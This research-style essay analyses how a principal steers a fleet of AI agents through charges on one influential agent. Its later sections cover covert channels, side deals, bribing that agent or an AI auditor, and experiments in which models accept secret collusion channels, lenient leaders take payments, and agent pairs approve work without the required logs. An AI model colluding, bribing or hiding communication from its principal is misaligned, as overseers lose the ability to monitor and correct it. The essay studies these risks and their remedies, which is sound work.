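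Carry-over helps a principal that takes it into account, especially when one agent has little influence. In the earlier example of agents that share only a crowded service, the others took up about 3 of every 4 requests that the major agent gave up, so the total fell by 1 request a minute. If training lowered every copy's preferred rate by 4 requests a minute, the agents would still offset about three-quarters of the reduction, but the total would fall by about 300 requests a minute.

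Training can also beat the best incentive in the worked example with one unit of excess load, where the principal's cost under its rule was 0.353. If the principal could train every copy to take the same action, its cost would be $2/11$, or about 0.18, the same as with perfect imitators. The copies would have to act differently in different roles for the cost to reach zero.

Shared weights also spread mistakes. If the merging agent learned to avoid a penalty by sending no requests, as a model trained only on penalties might, every copy could learn to do the same. The update would also affect any other fleet that loaded the new weights.

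An incentive in one agent's prompt reaches only that instance, so the three-level model applies much as before. The principal can also withdraw the incentive in seconds. But if the model tends to ignore stated charges, choosing another copy as the major agent won't help.

The minor agents still have to predict how the major agent will respond, and copies may be good at this. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models open questions, such as naming a city. When two copies of a model were rewarded for giving the same answer, they matched 72 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for pairs of people. But telling a model that the other player was an identical copy made little difference. The copies may match mainly because they have the same habits, which are less useful for predicting an agent whose prompt includes a charge when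 the others' prompts don't.

### Errors that do not average out

In a large fleet of independent agents, individual errors cancel out. To see what happens when they don't, give each agent's error a variance of 1 and let every pair of errors have correlation $\rho$. The sum of $N$ errors then has $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances, so the variance of their average is

$$\frac{N+N(N-1)\rho}{N^2}=\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}.$$

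The average of $n$ independent errors has a variance of $1/n$. The fleet is therefore only as good at averaging as

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent agents. With 1,000 agents and $\rho=0.3$, that is about 3.3. Adding more agents barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed $1/\rho$.

Most measurements of $\rho$ come from questions with known answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, collected 2.5 million rough numerical estimates from 15 models. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced a single agent's error by a median of only 1.7 per cent. If the copies' errors had been independent and unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74 per cent. Debate made the copies' answers much more alike but left the shared error almost unchanged.

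Using different models makes errors less alike, but not independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how one sentence relates to another, and together they were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), on reasoning problems, and *Hidden Clones* (2026), on questions about images, report that errors are more alike within a model family than across families. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of forecasts by models from three companies had a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters.

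| Source | Agents compared | Correlation of errors | Most independent agents they can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Copies of one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | Different models | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | Copies of one model | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | Different families | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| *Hidden Clones* | Same family | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| *Hidden Clones* | Different families | 0.53 | 1.9 |
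| Kohli | Mostly different families | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Different companies | 0.77 | 1.3 |

A principal can't assume that models from different developers make independent errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a checker from another family shared as many errors with the model it checked as one from the same family did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more errors in common. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model, compared with an average of 0.90 among a group of other models. The principal therefore has to measure the correlation for the models and tasks it plans to use.

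In these tests, every agent generally got the same question. Agents in a working fleet see different queues and delays, so their errors are probably less correlated. But even a modest correlation makes the fleet's average much noisier. If each of 300 agents has a random error in its rate with a standard deviation of 1 request a minute, the average error has a standard deviation of 0.06 if the errors are independent and 0.55 if the correlation between any two agents' errors is $\rho=0.3$. A principal trying to estimate the influence weight would then need many more rounds, and a larger fleet wouldn't reduce the number of rounds much.

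The main theorem can still hold when copies of a model make correlated errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that two copies' errors are uncorrelated after subtracting the model's average error on the question. If we treat that shared error as part of the common shock, the signals are again independent given the shock. But averaging doesn't cancel the shared error, so the minor agents' average stays unpredictable however many agents there are.

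Copies do give the principal one advantage. The principal sees the major agent's signal, and if it can check that signal against its own data on the service, it learns roughly how the minor agents have misread the situation. This would reduce the standard deviation of their average error from 0.95 to 0.30 when $\rho=0.9$, but only from 0.55 to 0.46 when $\rho=0.3$.

Shared habits are most harmful when agents need to do different things. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) notes that agents can safely share a random policy on a crowded resource, as long as each makes its own random draw. Problems arise when they reason the same way from the same history. Suppose 300 agents each decide whether to send a request in a given second to a service that can handle 200. If each agent independently sends with a probability of 0.6, the service is overloaded less than 1 per cent of the time. If they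 all make the same decision, with the same 0.6 probability of sending, it is overloaded 60 per cent of the time.

When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded copies of a language model for giving different answers, the copies still matched 27 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for people. Matches became less common when the researchers paired different models, or told a model to list many valid answers and choose one at random. A principal could also use software to add a random delay before each agent's next request, which requires no incentive and no reasoning by the agents.

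### Whether a copy should expect its twins to follow

An agent that knows the others are copies of itself might doubt that they would keep their strategies if it changed its own. If it decides to exceed its target, the copies may decide the same thing for the same reasons.

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Philosophers disagree about what an agent should do if the other player is its exact copy.

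*Causal decision theory* recommends defecting. The agent's choice has no effect on its twin's, so the agent should compare its options with the twin's action held fixed. Their choices may match because the same training shaped both agents, but the agent's choice can't change that past training. *Evidential decision theory* recommends cooperating, because an agent's cooperation is strong evidence that its twin will cooperate too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a theory of agents that treat their own deliberation as evidence about others who reason similarly, and criticises the causal view for ignoring this link.

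Supporters of the evidential view can point out that twins who cooperate end up better off than twins who defect. A causal theorist would reply that each cooperating twin benefits from the other's choice and would have done even better by defecting. Supporters of the evidential view can answer that if two copies run the same computation on the same prompt, one can't defect while the other cooperates. That answer is less convincing for a fleet, where each copy has its own prompt and history.

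*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) proposes an equilibrium that covers the range between these views. An agent considering a new strategy assumes that each other agent will switch to the same strategy with probability $b$ and otherwise keep its current one. This is a Nash equilibrium when $b=0$, and when $b=1$ the agents choose whichever common strategy is best for all of them.

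This would transform the common incentive that failed in large fleets. In that example, each agent's cost was $(x_i-14)^2+Q(\bar x-10)$, and the principal wanted a rate of 10. An agent that moves by $d$ now expects the average to move by $d\,[1+(N-1)b]/N$, so the slope the principal needs is

$$Q=\frac{8N}{1+(N-1)b}.$$

This is 8 times the effective-number formula, with $b$ in place of $\rho$. For 300 agents, the slope falls from 2,400 with $b=0$ to about 600 with $b=0.01$, 26 with $b=0.3$ and 8 with $b=1$. If $b$ is above zero, the slope stays bounded as the fleet grows.

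But the principal would have to know $b$. If it sets a slope of 2,400 and the agents act as though $b=0.01$, each expects an extra request to cost it about 32 credits instead of 8. They all stop sending requests, and the principal owes each agent a rebate of 24,000 credits. If it sets a slope of 8 and each agent treats the others' actions as fixed, each still sends almost 14 requests.

Kundu and colleagues also tested nine models in the prisoner's dilemma, telling them how similar they were to the other player on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six always defected at 0 and always cooperated at 100, reaching full cooperation between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80 and not at all at 100. The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs, which suggests that many cooperated because they expected the other player to match them.

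Two of the five models in a follow-up test recognised that a similarity score based on random coin tosses is uninformative, but even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. A principal could therefore raise $b$ with a meaningless label, but so could anyone else. Cooperation was also much harder to achieve with more than two players. Kundu and colleagues' general guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of agents grows. With 300 agents and $b=0.99$, an agent's payoff in equilibrium could still be lower than under the best common strategy by up to 95 per cent of the payoff range.

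Other experiments suggest that the effect depends heavily on wording. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models contribute points to a shared pool and sometimes told them that they were playing against themselves. Being told this made all four models contribute less when both players had instructions to put collective welfare first, but it made several contribute more when the instructions were selfish. Most of these effects shrank after the researchers reworded the prompts and stopped repeating the opponent's name in every round.

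An agent might also care about what happens to its copies, whether or not it expects them to act as it does. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that shared weights don't guarantee this, because each copy's goals may refer only to itself. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, tested whether models care about other instances by letting them trade credits with one in a simulated economy. GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted its own shutdown to earn 10,000 credits for an instance described as its "continuation". It almost never did so for a "fork", though the descriptions were otherwise identical. Claude Fable 5.1 usually valued another instance's credits as highly as its own, even if the other instance had different weights.

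Concern for the minor agents, which lose credits when they are out of step with the major agent, would make it far harder to steer through one agent. Suppose the major agent counts each credit lost by a minor agent as $\beta$ credits of its own. The charge that keeps it at 6 is then

$$8+1{,}196\,\beta$$

credits per request, because moving one request closer would save the 299 minor agents about 4 credits each. With $\beta=0.01$ the charge is about 20 credits, and with $\beta=1$ it is 1,204. Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' behaviour in such tests changes with the framing, so neither value is a safe assumption.

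### The provider as the player

One way to avoid the dispute about copies is to treat the company that supplies the model as the player. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) studies a large population of clients who play many rounds of the same game in parallel. Each client follows one provider's instructions, and each provider wants to maximize its own clients' total payoff. A provider that tells two clients to cooperate controls both choices, so it doesn't have to infer one from the other.

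Shaki and colleagues prove that providers can change the possible outcomes only if at least one of them guides clients in more than one role. For example, if one provider advises only buyers and another only sellers, the possible outcomes are the same as if the clients chose for themselves. A provider that advises both sides takes account of how its clients affect one another.

In their prisoner's dilemma, both players get −2 if both cooperate and −4 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets −5 and the defector gets 0. One provider guides 90 per cent of the clients in each role, and the other guides 10 per cent. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells all its clients to cooperate and the small one tells all its clients to defect. Their average payoffs per client are

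$$0.9\times(-2)+0.1\times(-5)=-2.3\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9\times0+0.1\times(-4)=-0.4.$$

The large provider's clients mostly meet one another, so they gain more from cooperating than they lose to the few defectors. Those defectors are the small provider's clients, who mostly meet cooperators and exploit them.

With these payoffs, the same behaviour remains an equilibrium as long as the large provider's share is above 60 per cent. The model keeps the shares fixed, though the large provider's clients would have good reason to move to the small one. Whether size is a disadvantage depends on the game. The larger provider does better in a game that rewards whoever is in the majority, and a provider of intermediate size does best in another. If the providers play repeatedly and are patient enough, they can sustain many other outcomes, including cooperation by both, because each can punish the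 other for deviating.

In a fleet, the minor agents alone fill 299 roles, so a provider that guides all of them already counts as guiding several. If it also guides the major agent and minimises the fleet's total cost, it will account for what the minor agents lose when the major agent slows down. A charge of 8 credits per request on the major agent would then slow it by only about 0.03 requests a minute. To bring it to 6 requests a minute, the principal would need a charge of 1,204 credits, the same as for a major agent that values the others' credits as highly as its own.

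The principal would do better to send the provider one bill for the whole fleet. The charge that works on each agent separately, 4 credits for every request above 8, would also work as a single bill. A common incentive works here because the provider alone controls the average. That makes the provider the natural party to give the incentive to, and the three-level game reduces to one with a single leader and a single follower.

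This requires a provider that acts as a player in the fleet's game, which Shaki and colleagues present as a possible future. They observe that providers today typically train models to give useful responses to individual users. A provider with millions of customers also has little reason to retrain a model because of charges on one fleet of 300 agents. A regulator that could charge the provider for every fleet using its model would have more influence, at least over habits that the weights determine, such as how quickly an agent resends a failed request.

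How fast one fleet merges code depends more on its prompts. Shaki and colleagues' results apply to any party whose instructions many clients follow, and a firm that runs the whole fleet fits that description better than the provider does. The firm can change all 300 prompts in an afternoon. If the 300 agents belong to 300 firms that use the same model, no single firm can do this. A principal that wants to change the fleet's pace without retraining the model then still has a reason to pay the merging agent.

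## Hidden communication and side deals

The other 299 agents may also have a reason to pay the merging agent. With an influence weight of 0.5, each of them loses 8 credits when the principal slows that agent to 6 requests a minute, so they could offer it something to stay at 10. The three-level model excludes such offers because it fixes what each player observes, gives the agents no way to communicate, and considers only deviations by one agent at a time. A *covert channel*, which is communication that the principal doesn't observe, undermines these assumptions in three ways.

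### Three ways around the incentive

The major agent can show the principal one behaviour and tell the minor agents about another. Suppose the principal's meter records 6 requests a minute, but the major agent is really keeping up a pace of 10 and tells the others so. The minor agents then choose 10. The charge is zero, and the principal sees perfect compliance from the major agent and no change in the fleet. False reports about conditions would work too. If the target is 10 on a normal day and 6 when the service is struggling, a major agent that always reports a normal day never has to slow down. (The model avoids this by letting the principal see the major agent's signal.)

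Lying to the minor agents is less of a threat. If the major agent runs at 6 but persuades them to expect 10, their losses double, so they would probably soon stop believing it.

The minor agents can also deviate together. Suppose a second branch of the code, with its own merging agent, costs 100 credits however many agents use it. No agent would pay 100 credits to save 8, but 13 agents could split the cost and each pay less than 8. They would then run at 10 while the major agent stayed at 6, as the principal asked. Game theorists call an equilibrium *strong* if no group can gain by deviating together, and a Nash equilibrium need not be strong.

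A joint deviation can even help the principal. In the worked example with one unit of excess load, each minor agent does 3/17 of a unit of work. If they agreed to do 4/17 each, and the other players kept to their targets, a minor agent's cost would fall from 0.187 to 0.166 and the principal's from 0.353 to 0.301.

Finally, the minor agents can pay the major agent to disobey. This *side deal* needs no false reports and no second branch.

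### How many agents it takes to bribe one

Complying costs the major agent 16 credits. Returning to 10 would save it those 16 credits but incur 32 in charges, for a net loss of 16. Each minor agent would save 8, so two of them could just cover that loss, and three could cover it with 8 credits to spare.

The same reasoning works for any target. To lower the minor agents' average by $D$, the principal has to slow the major agent by $D/w$, with a charge of $2D/w$ per request. If the major agent goes back to 10, it pays $2D^2/w^2$ in charges and saves $D^2/w^2$ of its own costs, for a net loss of $D^2/w^2$. Each minor agent saves $D^2/w$. A group of $n$ minor agents can therefore afford the bribe if

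$$n\,\frac{D^2}{w}>\frac{D^2}{w^2},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n>\frac1w.$$

Because $D$ cancels, a gentler target doesn't protect the principal. A smaller influence weight $w$ does, but it makes steering through one agent more expensive. By the earlier calculation, compensating one agent is cheaper than compensating all $N$ only if $w$ is greater than $1/\sqrt N$. In that case $1/w$ is less than $\sqrt N$, and any fleet of three or more has more than $\sqrt N$ minor agents, which is enough to pay the bribe.

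The condition covers only a full return to 10, and smaller deals are easier. At the target, the charge exactly cancels what the major agent would gain by speeding up slightly, so a small step costs it almost nothing. Each minor agent gains about 4 credits per request from that step. Even one minor agent can therefore strike a worthwhile deal. For a group of $n$, the joint gain is largest when the major agent runs at

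$$m=10-\frac{D/w}{1+nw}.$$

| Minor agents in the deal | Joint gain if the major agent returns to 10 | Rate with the largest joint gain | Joint gain at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8 | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 8.4 | 14.4 |
| 10 | 64 | 9.3 | 66.7 |
| 299 | 2,376 | almost 10 | 2,376 |

The minor agents might not all contribute to the bribe, because each benefits when the major agent speeds up, whether or not it paid. But even if only one agent pays, the major agent speeds up from 6 to 7.3. Once the others notice, their average rises from 8 to about 8.7, and the principal loses a third of the reduction it wanted.

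A minor agent could bribe the merging agent without using credits, for instance by taking over some of its work. A major agent that doesn't care about credits would be harder to bribe with them, but the principal's charge wouldn't influence it either.

The principal would see that the major agent was running too fast and paying the charge, but not why. If the principal was still estimating the agents' costs from their responses, it might conclude that the major agent dislikes slowing down more than it had thought.

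### Steeper charges and audits

The obvious response is to raise the charge. A steeper version of $8(m-6)$ would overshoot if nobody offered a bribe, because the major agent would slow below 6 to collect rebates. The principal should therefore charge for requests above 6 and pay nothing for requests below it. To rule out every deal with $n$ minor agents, the charge per request has to be at least

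$$\frac{2D}{w}(1+nw)=8+4n.$$

That is 20 credits for a group of three and 1,204 for all 299. The charge on the major agent now has to grow with the size of the fleet, as the slope of a common incentive does.

A steep charge, like the steep common levy, penalizes accidents. Suppose the major agent's rate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 request a minute. With a charge of 1,204 credits per request, the major agent would aim for about 3.7 requests a minute to stay clear of the threshold, and the minor agents would slow to about 6.8 instead of 8. The principal could correct for this by raising the threshold, but it would have to know the size of the errors.

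With random audits, the principal can keep the original charge. It inspects the agents' messages and transfers in a fraction $p$ of rounds and imposes a fine $F$ if it finds a side deal. If audits catch every deal in the rounds they cover, a deal stops being worthwhile when $pF$ exceeds the joint gain from it. With audits in 5 per cent of rounds, the fine must be about 290 credits for a deal with three minor agents and 47,500 for a deal with all 299. Doubling the number of audits halves the required fine.

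The principal pays for every audit, and honest agents pay a fine when an audit wrongly reports a side deal. If 1 per cent of audits make this mistake, the fine that deters all 299 agents costs a compliant major agent about 24 credits a round on average, more than it loses by slowing down. If audits miss half the deals, the fine has to double, which also doubles the cost of false alarms.

If the auditor is another AI agent, the others may be able to bribe it too. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) studies deals in which a worker pays a supervisor to stop monitoring, as well as the more familiar deals to misreport what the supervisor has found. It shows that the principal can ignore deals to stop monitoring if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply.

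### Lessons from human hierarchies

The economics of such deals goes back to *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), which analyses a principal, a supervisor and a worker. In one example, the worker makes parts, some of them faulty. The principal can't judge their quality in time to base anyone's pay on it, so the supervisor tests a sample and reports the number of faults.

If the principal can see every payment, it gives the supervisor a fixed wage, so the supervisor has no reason to lie and the principal can base the worker's pay on the reports. But if the worker can secretly reward the supervisor, they both do best when the supervisor reports few faults and they share what the worker earns. Tying the supervisor's wage to the reports doesn't help, because the two can undo any such scheme between themselves. The principal learns nothing, whatever it pays, so it wouldn't hire a supervisor.

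A major agent is harder to corrupt than this supervisor. A supervisor on a fixed wage loses nothing by filing a false report, so any favour is enough to bribe it. The principal sees the major agent's rate and charges for it, so a bribe to return the rate fully to 10 must be worth at least 16 credits. But if the major agent can misreport its rate or the state of the service, it is about as easy to corrupt as the supervisor.

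Tirole argues that secret rewards in organisations are mostly non-monetary, and that long relationships help people to enforce them. This gives firms a reason to use outside consultants and governments a reason to move civil servants around, even though both lose experience by doing so. He also expects organisations to rely on impersonal rules and to give middle managers less discretion than their knowledge would justify.

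Tirole's other remedy is to tie the supervisor's pay to a result that everyone can observe. In the request-rate example, the principal could keep the charge of $8(m-6)$ and also charge the major agent for every request by which the minor agents' average exceeds 8. The original model assumes that the principal can't observe that average, but a company that runs a shared service can usually get it from its records.

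Suppose first that a deal can bind the major agent but not the minor agents, who respond as they like. If the major agent sends one more request and all the minor agents know, their average rises by half a request. The full group gains 1,204 credits from the first such request, and the original charge offsets 8 of them. The new charge must offset the other 1,196. Since the average rises by only half a request, the new charge must be 2,392 credits per request of excess in the average. The same charge also stops smaller groups, because their gain and their effect on the average shrink in the same proportion.

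This slope is about as steep as the common levy's for a fleet of 300, but only the major agent faces it. That agent also pays for the minor agents' mistakes. If each minor agent's rate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1, the major agent pays about 55 credits a round on average, even when everyone complies. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, as they might when the agents are copies of one model, it pays about 525.

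The principal can return the average amount as a flat grant. If the major agent's owner cares only about its average income, the remedy then costs the principal nothing beyond what it spends on measurement. An owner that dislikes risk would want more than the average back. Tirole similarly concludes that hidden deals do no harm if the supervisor is indifferent to risk and the observed result is a sum of money that captures everything the principal cares about, because the supervisor can then bear the whole risk.

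Now suppose that a deal can bind the minor agents too. The cheapest way for the fleet to keep the average at 8 is for everyone, including the major agent, to run at about 8. The agents' losses fall from 2,408 credits to about 1,200, plus a charge of 16 on the major agent, and the principal still gets the average it wanted. The side deal has become useful. (The charge must not turn into a rebate below 8, or the agents could all slow to 6 and share the money.)

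This fits research on firms. According to *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives* (Mookherjee, 2006), collusion among agents typically widens the range of cases in which no other arrangement would do better than delegation, given what the principal doesn't know. A principal that can't prevent agents from making deals may do better to hold one of them responsible for the result and let that agent make the deals.

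### Collusion among AI agents

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. A system can learn that colluding benefits it, even if nobody intended it to collude. When German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two stations, which suggests that the algorithms had learned to avoid competing. Hammond and colleagues described most earlier research on AI collusion as speculative or limited to simple settings.

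Experiments with language models have since become more common, and AI agents have also coordinated without disclosing it outside experiments. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody had approved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

Many models accept a private channel when offered one. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered one to agents in two competitive games and told them it was secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of the 12 models accepted at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused. But when the offer did not mention that the channel was unfair, Claude always accepted it and Qwen accepted it 58 per cent of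 the time.

A channel opened only if both partners agreed. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer, but it often chose Claude as its partner, so only 30 per cent of its channels opened. A bribe also requires the recipient's consent, so a principal could protect itself by choosing a major agent that refuses bribes. It should test candidates with several wordings of the offer, because a minor agent is unlikely to describe its own offer as unfair.

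Agents with a private channel won't necessarily use it against the others. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models by giving two members of a cooperating team a private channel, without suggesting that they collude. The pair gained relative to the rest of the team with 11 of the models. This is weak evidence that the channel had an effect, because about half the models would show a gain by chance if it had none. When instructed to maximise their joint reward, the pair gained with 15 models.

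Messages did not reliably predict actions. Without a suggestion to collude, the pair's conversations looked clearly more collusive for only two models. In other cases, agents planned to collude but then acted normally. An audit that only reads messages could therefore miss some deals and punish agents for others they never carried out.

Nakamura and colleagues also simulated hospitals in which one agent controlled the shared resources. Groups instructed to pursue their own aims succeeded more reliably when they included that agent, while groups of ordinary departments often achieved little even when they tried. For the same reason, minor agents have more to gain from a deal with the major agent than from deals with one another.

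The experiment closest to the bribery calculation is Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*. In 4,320 games, five agents decided how much to contribute to a shared pool, and one of them, the leader, could fine the others. In most of the games, members could also offer the leader private payments. When GPT-5.6 Luna played all the roles, members who contributed nothing got much smaller fines if they offered a payment:

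| Leader's instructions | Average fine without an offer | Average fine with an offer |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise its own payoff | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| Also maximise the group's earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| Put the group's earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 |

With Claude Haiku 5.5, by contrast, members rarely offered payments, and leaders didn't reduce fines for those who did. But leaders sometimes fined members so heavily that the fines cancelled much of the benefit of cooperation.

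Baltaji and Varshney then replaced one member with a program that contributed nothing and offered the leader a single point each round. In the Luna groups, total earnings fell by 15 to 19 per cent. Some of that was due to the missing contribution, but the other members also contributed less under two of the three kinds of leader. Such a small bribe can work because the leader loses almost nothing directly by being lenient. The leader is more like Tirole's supervisor than like a major agent, which has to pay the principal's charge when it disobeys.

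Publishing every member's contributions, offers and fines made matters worse, and the same program then cut the Luna groups' earnings by 20 to 26 per cent. The other members could see that someone was contributing nothing, and perhaps that it was going unpunished, but they could not remove the leader. If a principal discloses side deals to the minor agents without stopping the deals, it may be showing those agents how much a deal costs.

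Rewarding the influential role can itself encourage deals. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents elected a manager who could reward and punish the rest. Only two of the six models made private deals when the job was unpaid, but all except GPT-4o did when it paid a salary of 5 tokens a round. These are older models, but the result suggests a risk in the flat grants that a principal might pay its major agent. If several agents could do the merging, such a grant would give them a reason to bargain for the job.

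### Remedies tested on AI agents

Enforced fines can reduce collusion without ending it. *Institutional AI* (2026) simulated markets in which AI firms chose how much to produce and could raise prices by producing less. On a scale where higher numbers mean more collusion, the median score was 3.5 with no rules, 3.0 with unenforced rules in the prompt, and 2.0 when a separate system issued warnings and fines. That system imposed 427 fines in 90 runs, so many firms evidently kept doing things it punished.

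Fines seem to work less well once collusion has become a habit. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work for bugs. The rules allowed an agent to approve its partner's work only after reading a complete log, but the logs were too long to send. The agents earned points for verdicts that matched the true quality of the work, which was usually good, so they learned to approve it without the log. Cahyono saved 45 pairs once both agents had begun doing this, then tried different remedies on each pair.

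| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Agents told that rewards have stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Both agents' memories wiped, rewards stopped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures measure how often both agents approved work without the log. Explaining the violation made the penalty far more effective for Luna, but only slightly more effective for the other two. A principal that announces a charge without mentioning side deals might therefore have little effect on agents already making them.

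When one agent was replaced but the rewards continued, the collusion returned, usually within five rounds, even if the new agent ran on a different model. Wiping both agents' memories is a drastic form of the job rotation that Tirole's theory favours. It has the same drawback, because an agent that merges code would forget what it knows about the code along with its side deals.

Cahyono's most successful remedy was to remove the cause by letting the agents send complete logs. The agents then read the logs and almost always rejected faulty work. This suggests that "collusion" is a harsh word for their earlier behavior, since the original rule told them to reject good work. The equivalent remedy for a fleet is to reduce what the incentive costs the agents that don't receive it. If the principal compensates each minor agent for the 8 credits it loses, but only while the major agent complies,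 the minor agents no longer gain from a bribe. That costs 2,392 credits a round, about twice as much as compensating the whole fleet under separate charges.

Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, used training instead, in a similar game. They first show why it isn't enough to penalise approvals that turn out to be wrong. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, with an extra penalty $\lambda$ for approving faulty work. If the partner's work is good with probability $p$, approving it unseen still pays unless

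$$\lambda\ge\frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

The penalty has to be about 11 points at $p=0.87$, the rate in the experiments, and 196 points at $p=0.99$. A more reliable partner requires a larger penalty because approvals turn out to be wrong less often.

Luo and colleagues therefore scored the agents in training on whether they had the required evidence. An agent lost a point for approving work without the log, even if the work was good. This reduced the share of rounds in which both agents approved without the log from 65 to 1 per cent, with no detectable change in how well they did their own tasks. A principal could likewise train the major agent to refuse any undisclosed payment, even if the payment doesn't lead to a worse result.

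The trained agent followed the rule even when its untrained partner kept approving work without the log. Nobody has tested whether an agent's resistance to bribes also holds when its partners are untrained. If it does, the principal would need to train only the major agent, though the minor agents could still open a second branch of the code without involving it.
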